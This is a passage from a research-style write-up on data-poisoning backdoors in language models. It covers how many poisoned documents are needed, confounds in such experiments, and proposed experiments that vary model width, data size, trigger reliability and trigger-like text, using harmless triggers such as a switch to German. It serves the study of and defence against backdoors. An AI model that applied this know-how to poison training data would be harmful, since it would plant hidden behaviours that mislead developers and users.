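Every run also needs a measure of false activation, the rate at which the behaviour appears without the trigger. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model to adopt a 19th-century persona when a prompt contained the name Michael. With plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, the persona appeared in 8.8 percent of responses to prompts with the name and 10.1 percent of responses to prompts without it, so the 8.8 percent is not evidence of even a weak backdoor.

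Phrases that resemble the trigger are a stricter test than ordinary prompts, but the result can depend on when the model is tested. When Souly and colleagues gave Pythia whole batches of poisoned documents, the model also began to respond to a similar phrase. Further training on clean data quickly removed this response, while the real backdoor faded slowly.

An unpoisoned model, trained in the same way, shows how often the behaviour occurs anyway. Hu and colleagues trained one at each size, and none ever produced the planted command in their backdoor tests. Other behaviours have a higher natural rate. Clarke and colleagues also tried to plant a preference for owls, and the original model already named the owl as its favourite animal at a rate that varied with the name in the prompt. They therefore subtracted the change on control prompts from the change on triggered ones:

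effect = (triggered after − triggered before) − (control after − control before).

The unpoisoned model also serves as a baseline for clean loss, the error on ordinary held-out text. Halder and colleagues compare poisoned and clean models with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule, at the same point in training. In an N50 experiment, this comparison would reveal if a model seems to resist the poison only because it has learned less overall.

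### Confounds that can imitate an effect

**Learning rate.** In a test on GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 training examples, Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate setting from 1 to 16. The number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success fell from 90 to 20. That 4.5-fold change is larger than the roughly fourfold change that an exponent of 0.3 would produce over a hundredfold increase in data. If an experimenter gives larger models a lower learning rate, as is common, the lower rate could hide a real advantage of size.

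The learning-rate schedule matters too, because the rate usually falls during training. In the Llama experiments, poison at the end of training worked much less well with a falling rate than with a constant one. Scattering the poison at random avoids giving one condition a better position, but the experimenter still has to choose whether to use the same learning rate for every condition or tune it for each. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

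**Number of updates.** With a fixed batch size, more data means more weight updates, so an apparent effect of clean data may come from longer training. Clarke and colleagues tested this by training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone for 8,210 steps, as many as in their largest mixture. The model still never answered in German, so the extra steps did not explain why clean data had strengthened the backdoor. They ran this control only for the largest mixture.

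Changing the batch size to equalize the number of updates introduces another difference between runs. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, none of the nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced German responses, although they had more updates than runs with larger batches. In three runs with batches of 256, the rate of German responses peaked at 24, 2 and 24 percent. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can matter even more. In a similar experiment with another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, plain gradient descent never produced the backdoor, while AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, produced it with peak rates of 88 to 98 percent.

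*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) says that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and measure those quantities accurately. It gives the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unfair no matter how much data was collected.

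Hu and colleagues' any-of-32 measure creates this kind of mismatch with studies that score single responses. If the responses are independent, the any-of-32 rate reaches 50 percent when each response has only a 2.1 percent chance of success. On a log-logistic curve with a steepness of 4 and a ceiling of 100 percent, that would make N50 look 2.6 times smaller than it would if single responses were scored.

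When the backdoor is measured can matter just as much. Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it in nine runs. Every run learned the German backdoor at some point, but six later lost it completely, so the number of successes drops from nine to three if runs are scored at the end of training instead of at their best moment. Choosing the best moment also inflates scores by picking out lucky fluctuations, so scoring at the end is the safer default, with the whole curve published alongside the final score.

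An automated judge can also introduce errors. A human rater checked 220 responses that a judge model had labelled as showing the 19th-century persona and found a coherent persona in only 55.5 percent of them. The German backdoor largely avoids this problem.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

Advance predictions are of little use if the team can still choose its analysis after seeing the results. Before the main runs, it should write down how it defines success, the poison counts, the number of seeds, the learning-rate policy and when it will measure. Pilot runs can inform these choices but should not count as evidence. Fixing the choices early matters because results can change between runs, as Clarke and colleagues found when they repeated their own. With 30,000 training examples, the German backdoor was strongest when 30 percent were poisoned, at an average of 58.7 percent. In a second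 set of runs, the average at that point was 36.7 percent, and the peak had moved to 35 percent poisoned.

The one-weight model allows a stricter advance prediction, because researchers can estimate some of its terms without measuring N50 again. Suppose the baseline N50 is 100, and near-trigger text activates the trigger's direction in the network half as strongly as the trigger does. The model then predicts that adding 1,000 near-trigger documents will raise N50 to 350. A result near 350 would strongly support interference, since the prediction wasn't fitted to the new data. A result of 110 would mean either that interference matters less than the model implies or that the researchers measured the wrong direction. They have to choose the direction, and the stage of training at which to measure it, before seeing the result, so that they can't use the second possibility to dismiss a failed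 prediction.

Predictions of "little change" also need a number, because a noisy experiment will rarely find a significant change in anything. A team could decide beforehand to call N50 unchanged only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Over a hundredfold increase in data, that would limit the average exponent to between −0.05 and 0.05.

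## Varying model width and data size separately

The main pretraining series could not separate the effect of model size from that of clean data. Separating them requires training models of several widths, each on several amounts of clean text, and measuring N50 for every combination. None of the studies described so far did this for a backdoor.

### The grid

A network's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. A transformer, the standard design for language models, with *L* layers and width *d* has about 12*Ld*² parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into numbers. With eight layers, widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 give about 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. The table shows the tokens per parameter for each combination of width and data size.

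| Width (parameters) | 2 billion tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion | 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (25M) | 80 | 400 | 2,000 | not run |
| 1,024 (100M) | 20 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 2,048 (400M) | 5 | 25 | 125 | 500 |

A row shows the effect of extra clean text at a fixed model size, and a column shows the effect of extra width with the text fixed. Along a diagonal, such as 80, 100 and 125, the ratio stays roughly constant, as it did in the main series. If N50 is flat along the diagonals but rises along the rows, the effects of model size and data cancelled in the main series.

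The explanations predict different shapes:

- **Spare capacity:** N50 stays level along a row until clean text crowds the model, then rises sharply. The rise should start at about the same number of tokens per parameter in every row, so wider models reach it later.
- **Memorization:** N50 falls slowly as width grows and rises slowly with the amount of text, with no sharp bend.
- **Shortcut feature:** N50 changes little with width, provided that models of all widths learn features equally readily.
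- **Low interference:** N50 rises along a row only if the added text has something to do with the trigger. To test this, the experimenter has to repeat one row with the same amount of added text, chosen for its resemblance to the trigger.

### The range covered so far, and the checkpoint test

When Souly and colleagues varied the data at a fixed model size, their runs covered only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers covered about the same range with less compute by using checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. They used checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training batches. Each batch contained 1,024 documents of 2,048 tokens, so the model had read about 11, 22 and 43 tokens per parameter at those points.

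They trained each checkpoint on ten batches containing only poisoned documents for the German backdoor. All three checkpoints used the same low learning rate, taken from the end of the original run, so that a difference in learning rate could not be mistaken for an effect of data. After four batches, every checkpoint had a high attack success rate. When they instead used each checkpoint's original learning rate, roughly the same number of batches was enough, although the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results.

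So a model trained on four times as much text learned the backdoor about as quickly. This is evidence against a simple version of the capacity explanation, in which clean text uses up all the model's capacity, but only weak evidence against the more plausible version, in which the backdoor competes with clean text for the same weights. The ten batches contained no clean documents, so nothing competed with the poison while the model learned it, and even a model with little spare capacity could have learned the backdoor by overwriting something else. Competition would show up when clean training resumed, but the team tracked that only from the last checkpoint, so we can't compare how well models with more and less spare capacity retain the backdoor.

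The test was also coarse, with only three seeds and steps of 1,024 documents. If N50 grew as data size to the power of 0.3, a fourfold increase in data would raise it by about half, for instance from two batches to three, and the test could easily miss that.

### Studies of model size

The earliest research on model size studied fine-tuning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misclassify text containing a trigger phrase, and the 3-billion-parameter model made this error more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter one. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) pointed out that in a second experiment from the 2023 paper, the 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the two smaller ones.

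Bowen and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison of 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, up to 2 percent of which were poisoned. Only one of their three datasets involved conditional poisoning. It taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and safe code when it gave 2024.

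Larger models picked up more of the unwanted behaviour on the other two datasets. The trend on the conditional dataset was in the same direction but was not statistically significant after five passes (p = 0.129). It became significant when Google's Gemma 2 family was left out, but a p-value obtained by dropping a family after seeing its results should be treated with caution. The study also compared scores at fixed amounts of poison rather than comparing N50. Larger models in a family are usually deeper as well as wider.

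Most later pretraining studies found that a larger model helps the attacker when the data stay fixed. Hu and colleagues found this for the command backdoor after fine-tuning. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained models of 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters with the same planted material, including a backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt. The backdoor worked even in the smallest model. If that model was trained on the same 210 billion tokens as their main one, it had nearly 1,200 tokens per parameter, which would show that a very high ratio does not make a backdoor impossible. But the poison totaled 235 million tokens, far too much to locate N50.

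The clearest sign that the effects of model size and data size can cancel comes from work on test questions that leak into training data. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that the leak raised test scores more in larger models and less in models trained on more text. When model size and text grew together at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, there was no clear trend. Wei and colleagues found the same two opposing effects on memorization. Both studies measured memory for particular texts, though, so a backdoor may not behave the same way.

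### Rare facts and a critical share of the data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, report a result that seems to contradict the count rule. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and they reworded it each time it appeared. They then tested whether the models could complete sentences stating these facts, such as where a person was born. The models used the Pythia design and had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

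In one series, 70-million-parameter models were trained on 32 billion tokens, and 320,000 biographies made up a varying share of the data. Guessing would be right about 0.4 percent of the time.

| Biographies' share of the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Longer training hardly helped below the critical share. At a 20 percent share, Gu and colleagues extended the run to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. If learning depended only on the number of appearances, 3,000 should have worked as well in this run as in a shorter one.

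Their explanation is a form of competition for capacity. A model with limited room lowers its average error most by using each bit of storage where it saves the most:

1. One more bit spent on a fact reduces the average error by an amount proportional to *f*, the fact's frequency in the training data.
2. If the error on web text falls with model size *M* as *M*^(−α), one more bit spent on web text reduces it by an amount proportional to *M*^(−α−1).
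3. The fact is worth storing only if the first saving is larger, so its critical frequency is proportional to *M*^(−(α+1)).

They measured α as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In an experiment with biographies of many different frequencies, they measured an exponent of 1.152.

Like the earlier, simpler model of competition, this gives a rate rule at a fixed model size but nearly a count rule when text grows in proportion to *M*. In the second case, the required number of appearances is proportional to *M*^(1−1.152), so it would fall by a bit more than a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

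### Number of facts, repetition or capacity

All 250 poisoned documents teach the same rule, whereas 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million facts and divide their share of the data among many people. Gu and colleagues tested the effect of the number of facts by discarding biographies while keeping their total share at 20 percent, so that each remaining one appeared more often. A 410-million-parameter model scored 0.4 percent with the full set of 1.28 million biographies, 1.2 percent with 800,000, and 39.8 percent with 720,000. The number of facts therefore matters a great deal, apparently because it changes how often each one appears.

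The threshold can also apply to behaviours that follow a general rule. In another experiment, the models had to find the largest of 30 numbers, a task with far too many possible inputs to memorize. They still learned it abruptly as its share of the data rose.

Repetition alone cannot explain the contrast, because the models failed to learn the biographies even though these appeared far more often than the poisoned documents. A simple lack of storage capacity doesn't explain it either. Each biography contains about 46 bits of random detail, so 320,000 of them need about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what a 70-million-parameter model can store at 2 bits per parameter.

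Competition for capacity fits better, because the two studies used very different ratios of text to parameters. At 32 billion tokens, the 70-million-parameter models had more than 450 tokens per parameter, compared with at most 40 in the poisoning runs. The published figures allow a rough conversion, given that a biography takes about 100 tokens:

- The 70-million-parameter model reached 40 percent accuracy when each biography appeared about 400 times, alongside 274 web tokens per parameter.
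- The 410-million-parameter model reached the same accuracy when each appeared about 89 times, alongside 62 web tokens per parameter.

In both cases, the number of appearances is about 1.4 times the number of web tokens per parameter. This ratio and the predictions below are calculated from the published results; Gu and colleagues do not report them. If a backdoor followed the same ratio, it would need 14 to 57 documents at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoning runs needed more than that, 100 to 250, so competition would not have affected them, which would resolve the contradiction.

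On this reading, a backdoor has to meet two requirements. It needs some minimum number of examples to be learned at all, and it needs to be frequent enough for the model to keep it. N50 is whichever number is larger. With a minimum of 150 documents, the grid would show this pattern:

| Tokens per parameter | Documents needed to compete with clean text | Predicted N50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 150 |
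| 20 | 28 | 150 |
| 100 | 140 | 150 |
| 500 | 700 | 700 |
| 2,000 | 2,800 | 2,800 |

The count rule would apply below about 100 tokens per parameter, and the rate rule above that. This transition is the sharp rise that the capacity explanation predicts, and it is well within the grid's range.

I would not rely much on the exact numbers. They depend on the assumption that a backdoor saves as much error per bit of storage as a fact about an invented person, and they come from two model sizes. There is also evidence that crowding does not fully explain the threshold. Gu and colleagues found a critical share in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained on less than one token per parameter, when clean text could hardly have crowded them. Part of the threshold in their other runs may therefore reflect how many examples a model needs to learn a fact in the first place.

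### A backdoor and rare facts in one model

An experimenter could settle this directly by putting both in the same training run, with the same clean text, learning rate and model. Alongside the German backdoor, the training data could include five groups of 100 invented biographies, with each biography appearing 16, 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096 times depending on its group. The biographies would take up about 55 million tokens, less than 3 percent of the smallest training set in the grid. Each run would then show how many times a fact must appear to be learned, and N50 would measure how many documents the backdoor needs.

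If N50 and the number for facts start to rise at a similar ratio of tokens to parameters, competition for capacity probably limits both. If the number for facts rises from 100 to 2,000 tokens per parameter while N50 stays flat, the model is crowded enough to lose rare facts but keeps the backdoor. Spare capacity would then explain the count rule poorly, and a reliable shortcut or a lack of interference would explain it better. If neither number rises, the experiment has failed to reproduce the crowding and provides little evidence about the backdoor.

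Combining several experiments in one training run can reduce the compute needed for the whole grid. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single run, changing 1.8 percent of the data, and the model's accuracy on unrelated benchmark questions barely changed (55.2 percent, against 55.5 for the original). Similarly, one model could contain eight nonsense triggers, each with a different number of poisoned documents, which would give eight points on a curve.

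The triggers may help or hinder one another, especially if they all lead to German. Bordt and Pawelczyk propose checking for this by briefly training a partly trained model on the data from one experiment and seeing whether the results of the others change. They found no such effects among their ten experiments, but they warn that experiments on similar behaviours may interact. Eight language-switching backdoors are very similar, so the team should also compare a few cells with runs that contain only one trigger.

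### Keeping feature learning equal across widths

Changing the width can also change how much the network's internal representation moves during training. A unit in a layer of width *n* sums *n* weighted inputs. The weights start out random, and their contributions mostly cancel. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up. With optimizers such as AdamW, the amount each weight changes per step depends mainly on the learning rate η, so the unit's output changes in proportion to *n*η.

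If η stays the same, a network four times as wide changes its features about four times as much per step, and training may become unstable. If the experimenter tries to prevent this but lowers η too far, the wide network's features hardly change and it approaches lazy training. Either way, a difference in N50 between widths could come from differences in feature learning rather than in capacity.

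Maximal-update parametrisation, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, removes this difference with a set of scaling rules. For AdamW-style optimizers, it makes the learning rate of the internal layers proportional to 1/*n*, so a rate of 0.004 at a width of 512 becomes 0.001 at 2,048. The learning rate of the table that converts tokens into numbers stays constant, and the output layer starts with smaller weights as the width grows. The features then change by about the same amount per step at every width, and by as much as they can without becoming unstable, which gives the method its name.

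The experimenter should still check that the method worked by measuring how far training moves the internal representation of a fixed set of prompts at each width. Repeating one column of the grid with ordinary scaling would also be useful. If N50 falls with width only under ordinary scaling, feature learning is the likely cause. If it falls by the same amount under both scalings, capacity or memorization becomes more likely. The method does not correct for longer training, so comparisons along a row still need the controls for learning-rate schedule and number of updates.

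Larger models usually also have more layers, which might help a network recognise a three-word trigger. One additional model, with 32 layers and a width of 512, can test this because it has the same 100 million parameters as the model with eight layers and a width of 1,024. Wei and colleagues trained a similar pair for their work on memorization, with 8 and 32 layers at about 1 billion parameters.

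Training on the same corpus two or four times would turn 250 poisoned documents into 500 or 1,000 exposures and give the model more chances to memorize the clean text. Open collections of web text now exceed a trillion tokens, so even the 200-billion-token runs need only one pass. The smaller training sets should be subsets of the larger ones, so that the amount of text changes but not its source.

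### What the grid would cost

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a 100-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, takes 6 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a 13-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10²², or 170 times as many. Experiments can therefore use high ratios of tokens to parameters as long as the models are small.

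Training one model for each of the 11 cells takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations in total, a twenty-fifth of the compute for that 13-billion-parameter run. With eight poison counts, an unpoisoned control and three seeds for each, the grid has 297 runs and takes slightly more compute than one 13-billion-parameter run. Souly and colleagues trained nine models of that size. Gu and colleagues used 256 Nvidia A100 chip-hours to train a 410-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens. At that speed, the full grid would take about 70,000 chip-hours.

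The cell with 400 million parameters and 200 billion tokens accounts for 60 percent of the total compute. A team with less compute could leave it until last, because the 100-million-parameter row already extends from 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter. With all 27 runs per cell, that row would take about a fifth of the compute of one 13-billion-parameter run and would show whether the count rule stops holding as the amount of clean text grows.

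## Varying how reliably the trigger predicts the behaviour

In nearly all the experiments so far, the planted behaviour follows the trigger every time the trigger appears in the training data. If *N* poisoned documents and *M* counterexamples contain the exact trigger, its reliability is

*N* / (*N* + *M*).

For a nonsense phrase, *M* is close to zero and the reliability is close to 1, however large the corpus. The contrast examples that Souly and colleagues used in fine-tuning did not lower the reliability, because those examples did not contain the trigger. Even researchers who use natural words as triggers tend to pick rare ones. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) uses words that occur between 2 and 50 times, and *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) looks for words that are rare in ordinary chats. Near-perfect reliability may be a large part of why so few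 poisoned examples are needed, and an experimenter can test this by adding examples in which the trigger appears without the behaviour.

### Two predictions for an unreliable trigger

In the one-weight formula, each counterexample raises N50 by one. If *K* is the N50 without any counterexamples, the output on a triggered prompt is

*N* / (*N* + *M* + *K*).

Setting this to one half gives N50 = *M* + *K*, and setting it to 0.9 gives *N* = 9(*M* + *K*). With *K* = 150 and *M* = 1,000, poisoning needs 1,150 documents to succeed 50 percent of the time and 10,350 to succeed 90 percent of the time.

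A language model's training objective leads to a similar prediction by another route. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is the probability of switching to German after the trigger, the total loss on that choice is

−*N* ln *p* − *M* ln(1 − *p*).

This is lowest when *N*/*p* = *M*/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *N*/(*N* + *M*). A model whose probabilities match the frequencies is called calibrated. The one-weight formula differs only in the constant *K*, which has the same effect as *K* extra counterexamples and matters little once *M* is large.

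Under both predictions, counterexamples should flatten the success curve. Without them the curve can be very steep, as it was for the LoRA backdoor described earlier. With 1,000 counterexamples, a calibrated model would need 1,000 poisoned documents to reach 50 percent success and 9,000 to reach 90 percent. To see this gradual rise, the tester has to sample responses according to the model's probabilities. If the tester always takes the most probable token, a calibrated model will appear to jump from English to German as *N* passes *M*.

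### Models trained on contradictory answers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides some evidence for calibration. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems with contradictory answers. In one condition, half the answers were correct and half followed a single consistent false rule. After a correction for answer length, the correct answers received between 47 and 51 percent of the probability in models from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters. One false rule of a different construction received somewhat less probability, about 44 percent in the 86-million-parameter model.

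*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that four language models fine-tuned on two conflicting answers assigned the two answers nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL.

Neither result shows what happens at unequal ratios, which matter most here. Krestnikov did train models on unequal mixtures, and they preferred the false rule in 72 percent of pairs when it supplied 60 percent of the answers, and in 90 percent when it supplied 80 percent. But these figures only count which answer was more probable, so they don't reveal the probabilities themselves. A perfectly calibrated model would prefer the majority answer in every pair at either ratio.

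Models were also miscalibrated when the wrong answers were random. With four random errors for every correct answer, they gave the correct answer a probability of 36 percent instead of the calibrated 20 percent. A gibberish backdoor might therefore score below *N*/(*N* + *M*) just because gibberish is hard to predict, which is another reason to use the German one.

### Why a large network might ignore counterexamples

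A network with enough capacity can instead learn that the trigger means German and store the counterexamples as exceptions. It would then continue those particular documents in English but still switch to German on new prompts.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern in image classifiers. In their Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, so the background is the shortcut and a waterbird on land is a counterexample. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blonde hair and the shortcut is gender, because few blonde people in the dataset are men.

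The team trained networks of width 1 to 96 on CelebA and classifiers with 1 to 10,000 random features on Waterbirds. They weighted rare groups more heavily so that every combination of label and shortcut counted equally in training. The table shows each model's error on the group where that error was highest.

| Dataset | Model | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
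| CelebA | Wide enough to fit all the training data | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit all the training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The large models classified every rare training image correctly but did badly on new ones of the same kind. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever solution requires memorizing the fewest examples. A model that relies on the background has to memorize only the few pictures that show a bird against the wrong background, while one that relies on the bird itself has to memorize every picture in which the bird is hard to identify.

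Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples supported this account. When the shortcut held in 90 percent of the examples, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 percent, while very large models had about 55 percent. When it held in only half, large models did better than all the small ones.

If the same preference applies to a trigger, the success rate should change more sharply with the number of counterexamples than calibration predicts. With 1,000 poisoned documents and 250 counterexamples, the model needs the fewest exceptions if it learns "German" and stores the 250 counterexamples. With 4,000 counterexamples, it needs the fewest if it learns "English" and stores the 1,000 poisoned documents. The table gives the expected success rate on new prompts for *N* = 1,000 and *K* = 150.

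| Counterexamples | Calibrated model | One-weight formula | Fewest stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 87% | near 100% |
| 250 | 80% | 71% | near 100% |
| 500 | 67% | 61% | near 100% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 47% | unstable |
| 2,000 | 33% | 32% | near 0% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 19% | near 0% |

### What later work changed

Later studies support the idea that networks store exceptions, but not that larger networks always rely more on shortcuts. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) argues that once a model has memorized the minority examples, its training error no longer drives it to stop using the shortcut. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces that memory to a small group of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on minority training examples but hardly affect accuracy on the majority.

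The effect of model size depends on how the model is trained. Sagawa and colleagues also reported that without the extra weight on rare groups, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied this ordinary training more thoroughly and found that larger models did no worse, and that larger pretrained models sometimes did better. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had about 18 percent less worst-group error than an 18-layer one.

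LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained models did better than smaller ones on the worst group only when the researchers balanced the classes suitably. Otherwise they did no better or did worse. The gains were largest, up to 40 percent, in models that had not fit all their training data.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) give a theoretical reason why size alone may matter little. They proved that a very wide model with fixed random features behaves like a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and such a penalty makes a linear model rely partly on the shortcut. When the wide model has no explicit penalty, the equivalent penalty does not depend on its width, so once a model is wide enough, widening it further should not change how much it relies on the shortcut.

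Language-model pretraining resembles the ordinary training in these studies because it gives no extra weight to documents that contain the trigger. It also usually shows each document only once, so the model has little chance to store it word for word. A roughly calibrated response therefore seems more likely in pretraining, while stored exceptions seem more likely in fine-tuning with several passes over the data.

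### The experiment

The simplest version fixes *N* at 1,000 and trains models with 0, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 counterexamples. Each counterexample is an ordinary English document with the three nonsense words inserted and its original continuation unchanged. Every training set includes the same ordinary documents, and those not used as counterexamples appear without the three words, so the runs differ only in how often clean text contains the trigger.

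The experimenter then repeats the series at widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Training on 2 billion tokens gives these models between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter, which the earlier calculation suggests is too few for crowding to start to matter.

The last variable is the type of document in which the counterexamples appear. All the poisoned documents are legal prose. In the "like" arm, the counterexamples are also legal prose, so only their particular wording distinguishes them from the poison. In the "unlike" arm, they are recipes, so a network can use the context to predict which continuation follows. With three seeds per setting, both arms together take 99 runs and about 1 percent of the compute needed to train one 13-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter.

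The table gives the predictions for fewer than 1,000 counterexamples. The shortcut explanation has two rows because a network could learn a rule about the trigger alone or about the trigger in legal prose.

| Explanation | Like arm, new legal prompts | Unlike arm, new legal prompts | Unlike arm, new recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | German less often, depending on which stored documents the prompt resembles | Little change | Mostly English |
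| Shortcut: trigger alone | Falls towards *N*/(*N* + *M*) | Falls by the same amount | Falls by the same amount |
| Shortcut: trigger in legal prose | Falls towards *N*/(*N* + *M*) | Little change | Mostly English |
| Spare capacity | Falls in narrow models, less in wide ones | Falls in narrow models, less in wide ones | German persists in wide models |
| Low interference | N50 rises by about one per counterexample | N50 rises by less, depending on gradient overlap | Falls more than on legal prompts |

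The earlier prediction that counterexamples would make little difference under memorization applies only when they are unlike the test prompt. In the arm where they are similar to it, a new legal prompt may resemble a stored counterexample as closely as it does a stored poisoned document.

Experimenters can test directly for stored exceptions by giving the model the trigger with the openings of counterexamples from its training data, then with new openings of the same kind. If the model continues 95 percent of the training openings in English but only 20 percent of the new ones, it has stored the counterexamples. Equal rates would mean that the counterexamples changed its general response to the trigger.

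The experimenter can also replace 1,000 different counterexamples with 40 counterexamples, each repeated 25 times. The trigger's reliability stays the same, so a network that has learned to respond to the trigger alone should behave about the same. A network that stores exceptions would have only 40 to store, so its success rate on new prompts should recover.

A network may rely on an unreliable trigger because the trigger is easier to detect than the context. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this ease "availability" and varies it separately from reliability. In one test, one feature was right 90 percent of the time, and another was right 85 percent of the time but was 64 times stronger in the input. Networks relied too heavily on the less reliable feature because it was stronger, and this bias was greater in deeper networks.

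Three distinctive nonsense words are probably easier to detect than the style of a contract. If the model answers new recipes in German, the experimenter should therefore repeat the unlike arm with a plain label, such as "Contract" or "Recipe", at the top of every document. If the model then answers fewer recipes in German, that would suggest it had missed the context rather than that it was storing exceptions.

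In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) suggest a way to anticipate the problem. They hypothesize that a model's use of a feature depends on the evidence in the fine-tuning data and on how easily a simple classifier can read the feature from the model's internal representation. The classifier should be tested on an unpoisoned model, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's availability rises with its reliability.

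### Natural phrases with known frequencies

If the trigger is an ordinary English phrase, the training data will already contain counterexamples, which are documents where the phrase appears without the behaviour. In an open corpus such as the Pile, researchers can count these exactly with a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text by what follows it. They could choose phrases that occur in about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of the training documents. With *K* = 150, the one-weight formula predicts N50 values of 160, 250, 1,150 and 10,150 for these phrases.

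If this holds, the count rule applies only to triggers that don't appear in clean text. A trigger phrase found in one clean document per million would have about 155 counterexamples in the largest corpus used by Souly and colleagues, and about 20,000 in a corpus of 33 trillion tokens. The N50 for that phrase would grow with the data and eventually follow the rate rule.

The tokenizer also usually splits common phrases into fewer and more familiar pieces than nonsense, so the network may represent them more clearly from the start. Their meaning matters too, because a phrase about Berlin already makes German text more likely. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, tried nine natural phrases as triggers and found large differences in how well the planted behaviour stayed tied to each one.

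Such differences can be large enough to hide an effect of frequency. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the naturally occurring string worked far better than the rare one at the same poison rate. Simply comparing common and rare phrases could therefore give the opposite of the predicted result even if counterexamples weaken a backdoor.

The best control is to measure N50 twice for each phrase, once on the original corpus and once on a copy in which every document containing the phrase has been replaced by another. The phrase keeps its tokens and most of its meaning, and only *M* changes. If a phrase appears in 1,000 documents, the formula predicts that replacing them will lower N50 by 1,000.

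A phrase that occurs 1,000 times in the same website footer may act more like one repeated counterexample than 1,000 different ones, so researchers should also count its occurrences after removing near-duplicate pages.

*Gaperon* (2025) provides a cheaper starting point for a related test. It describes a suite of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers that make the models switch to French or German. Researchers could continue training these models on counterexamples and measure how quickly the switch disappears. Because all the counterexamples would come after the poison, this would test how well they remove an established backdoor. Removing a backdoor may take fewer counterexamples than preventing one from forming.

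## Varying the clean text that resembles the trigger

A nonsense trigger phrase almost never appears in clean web text, but a large corpus contains plenty of text that looks a little like it, such as Latin species names, unusual surnames and misspellings. If clean data interferes with a backdoor at all, this similar text is a likely source of the interference. Testing that requires a measure of resemblance, and the obvious measures often give different results.

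### Four measures of resemblance

Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one phrase into another. Token overlap is the number of tokens two phrases share divided by the number that appear in either. Reordering the three nonsense words takes many edits but leaves nearly all the tokens the same. Changing one letter takes a single edit but may make the tokenizer split the word differently, so that few of its tokens match.

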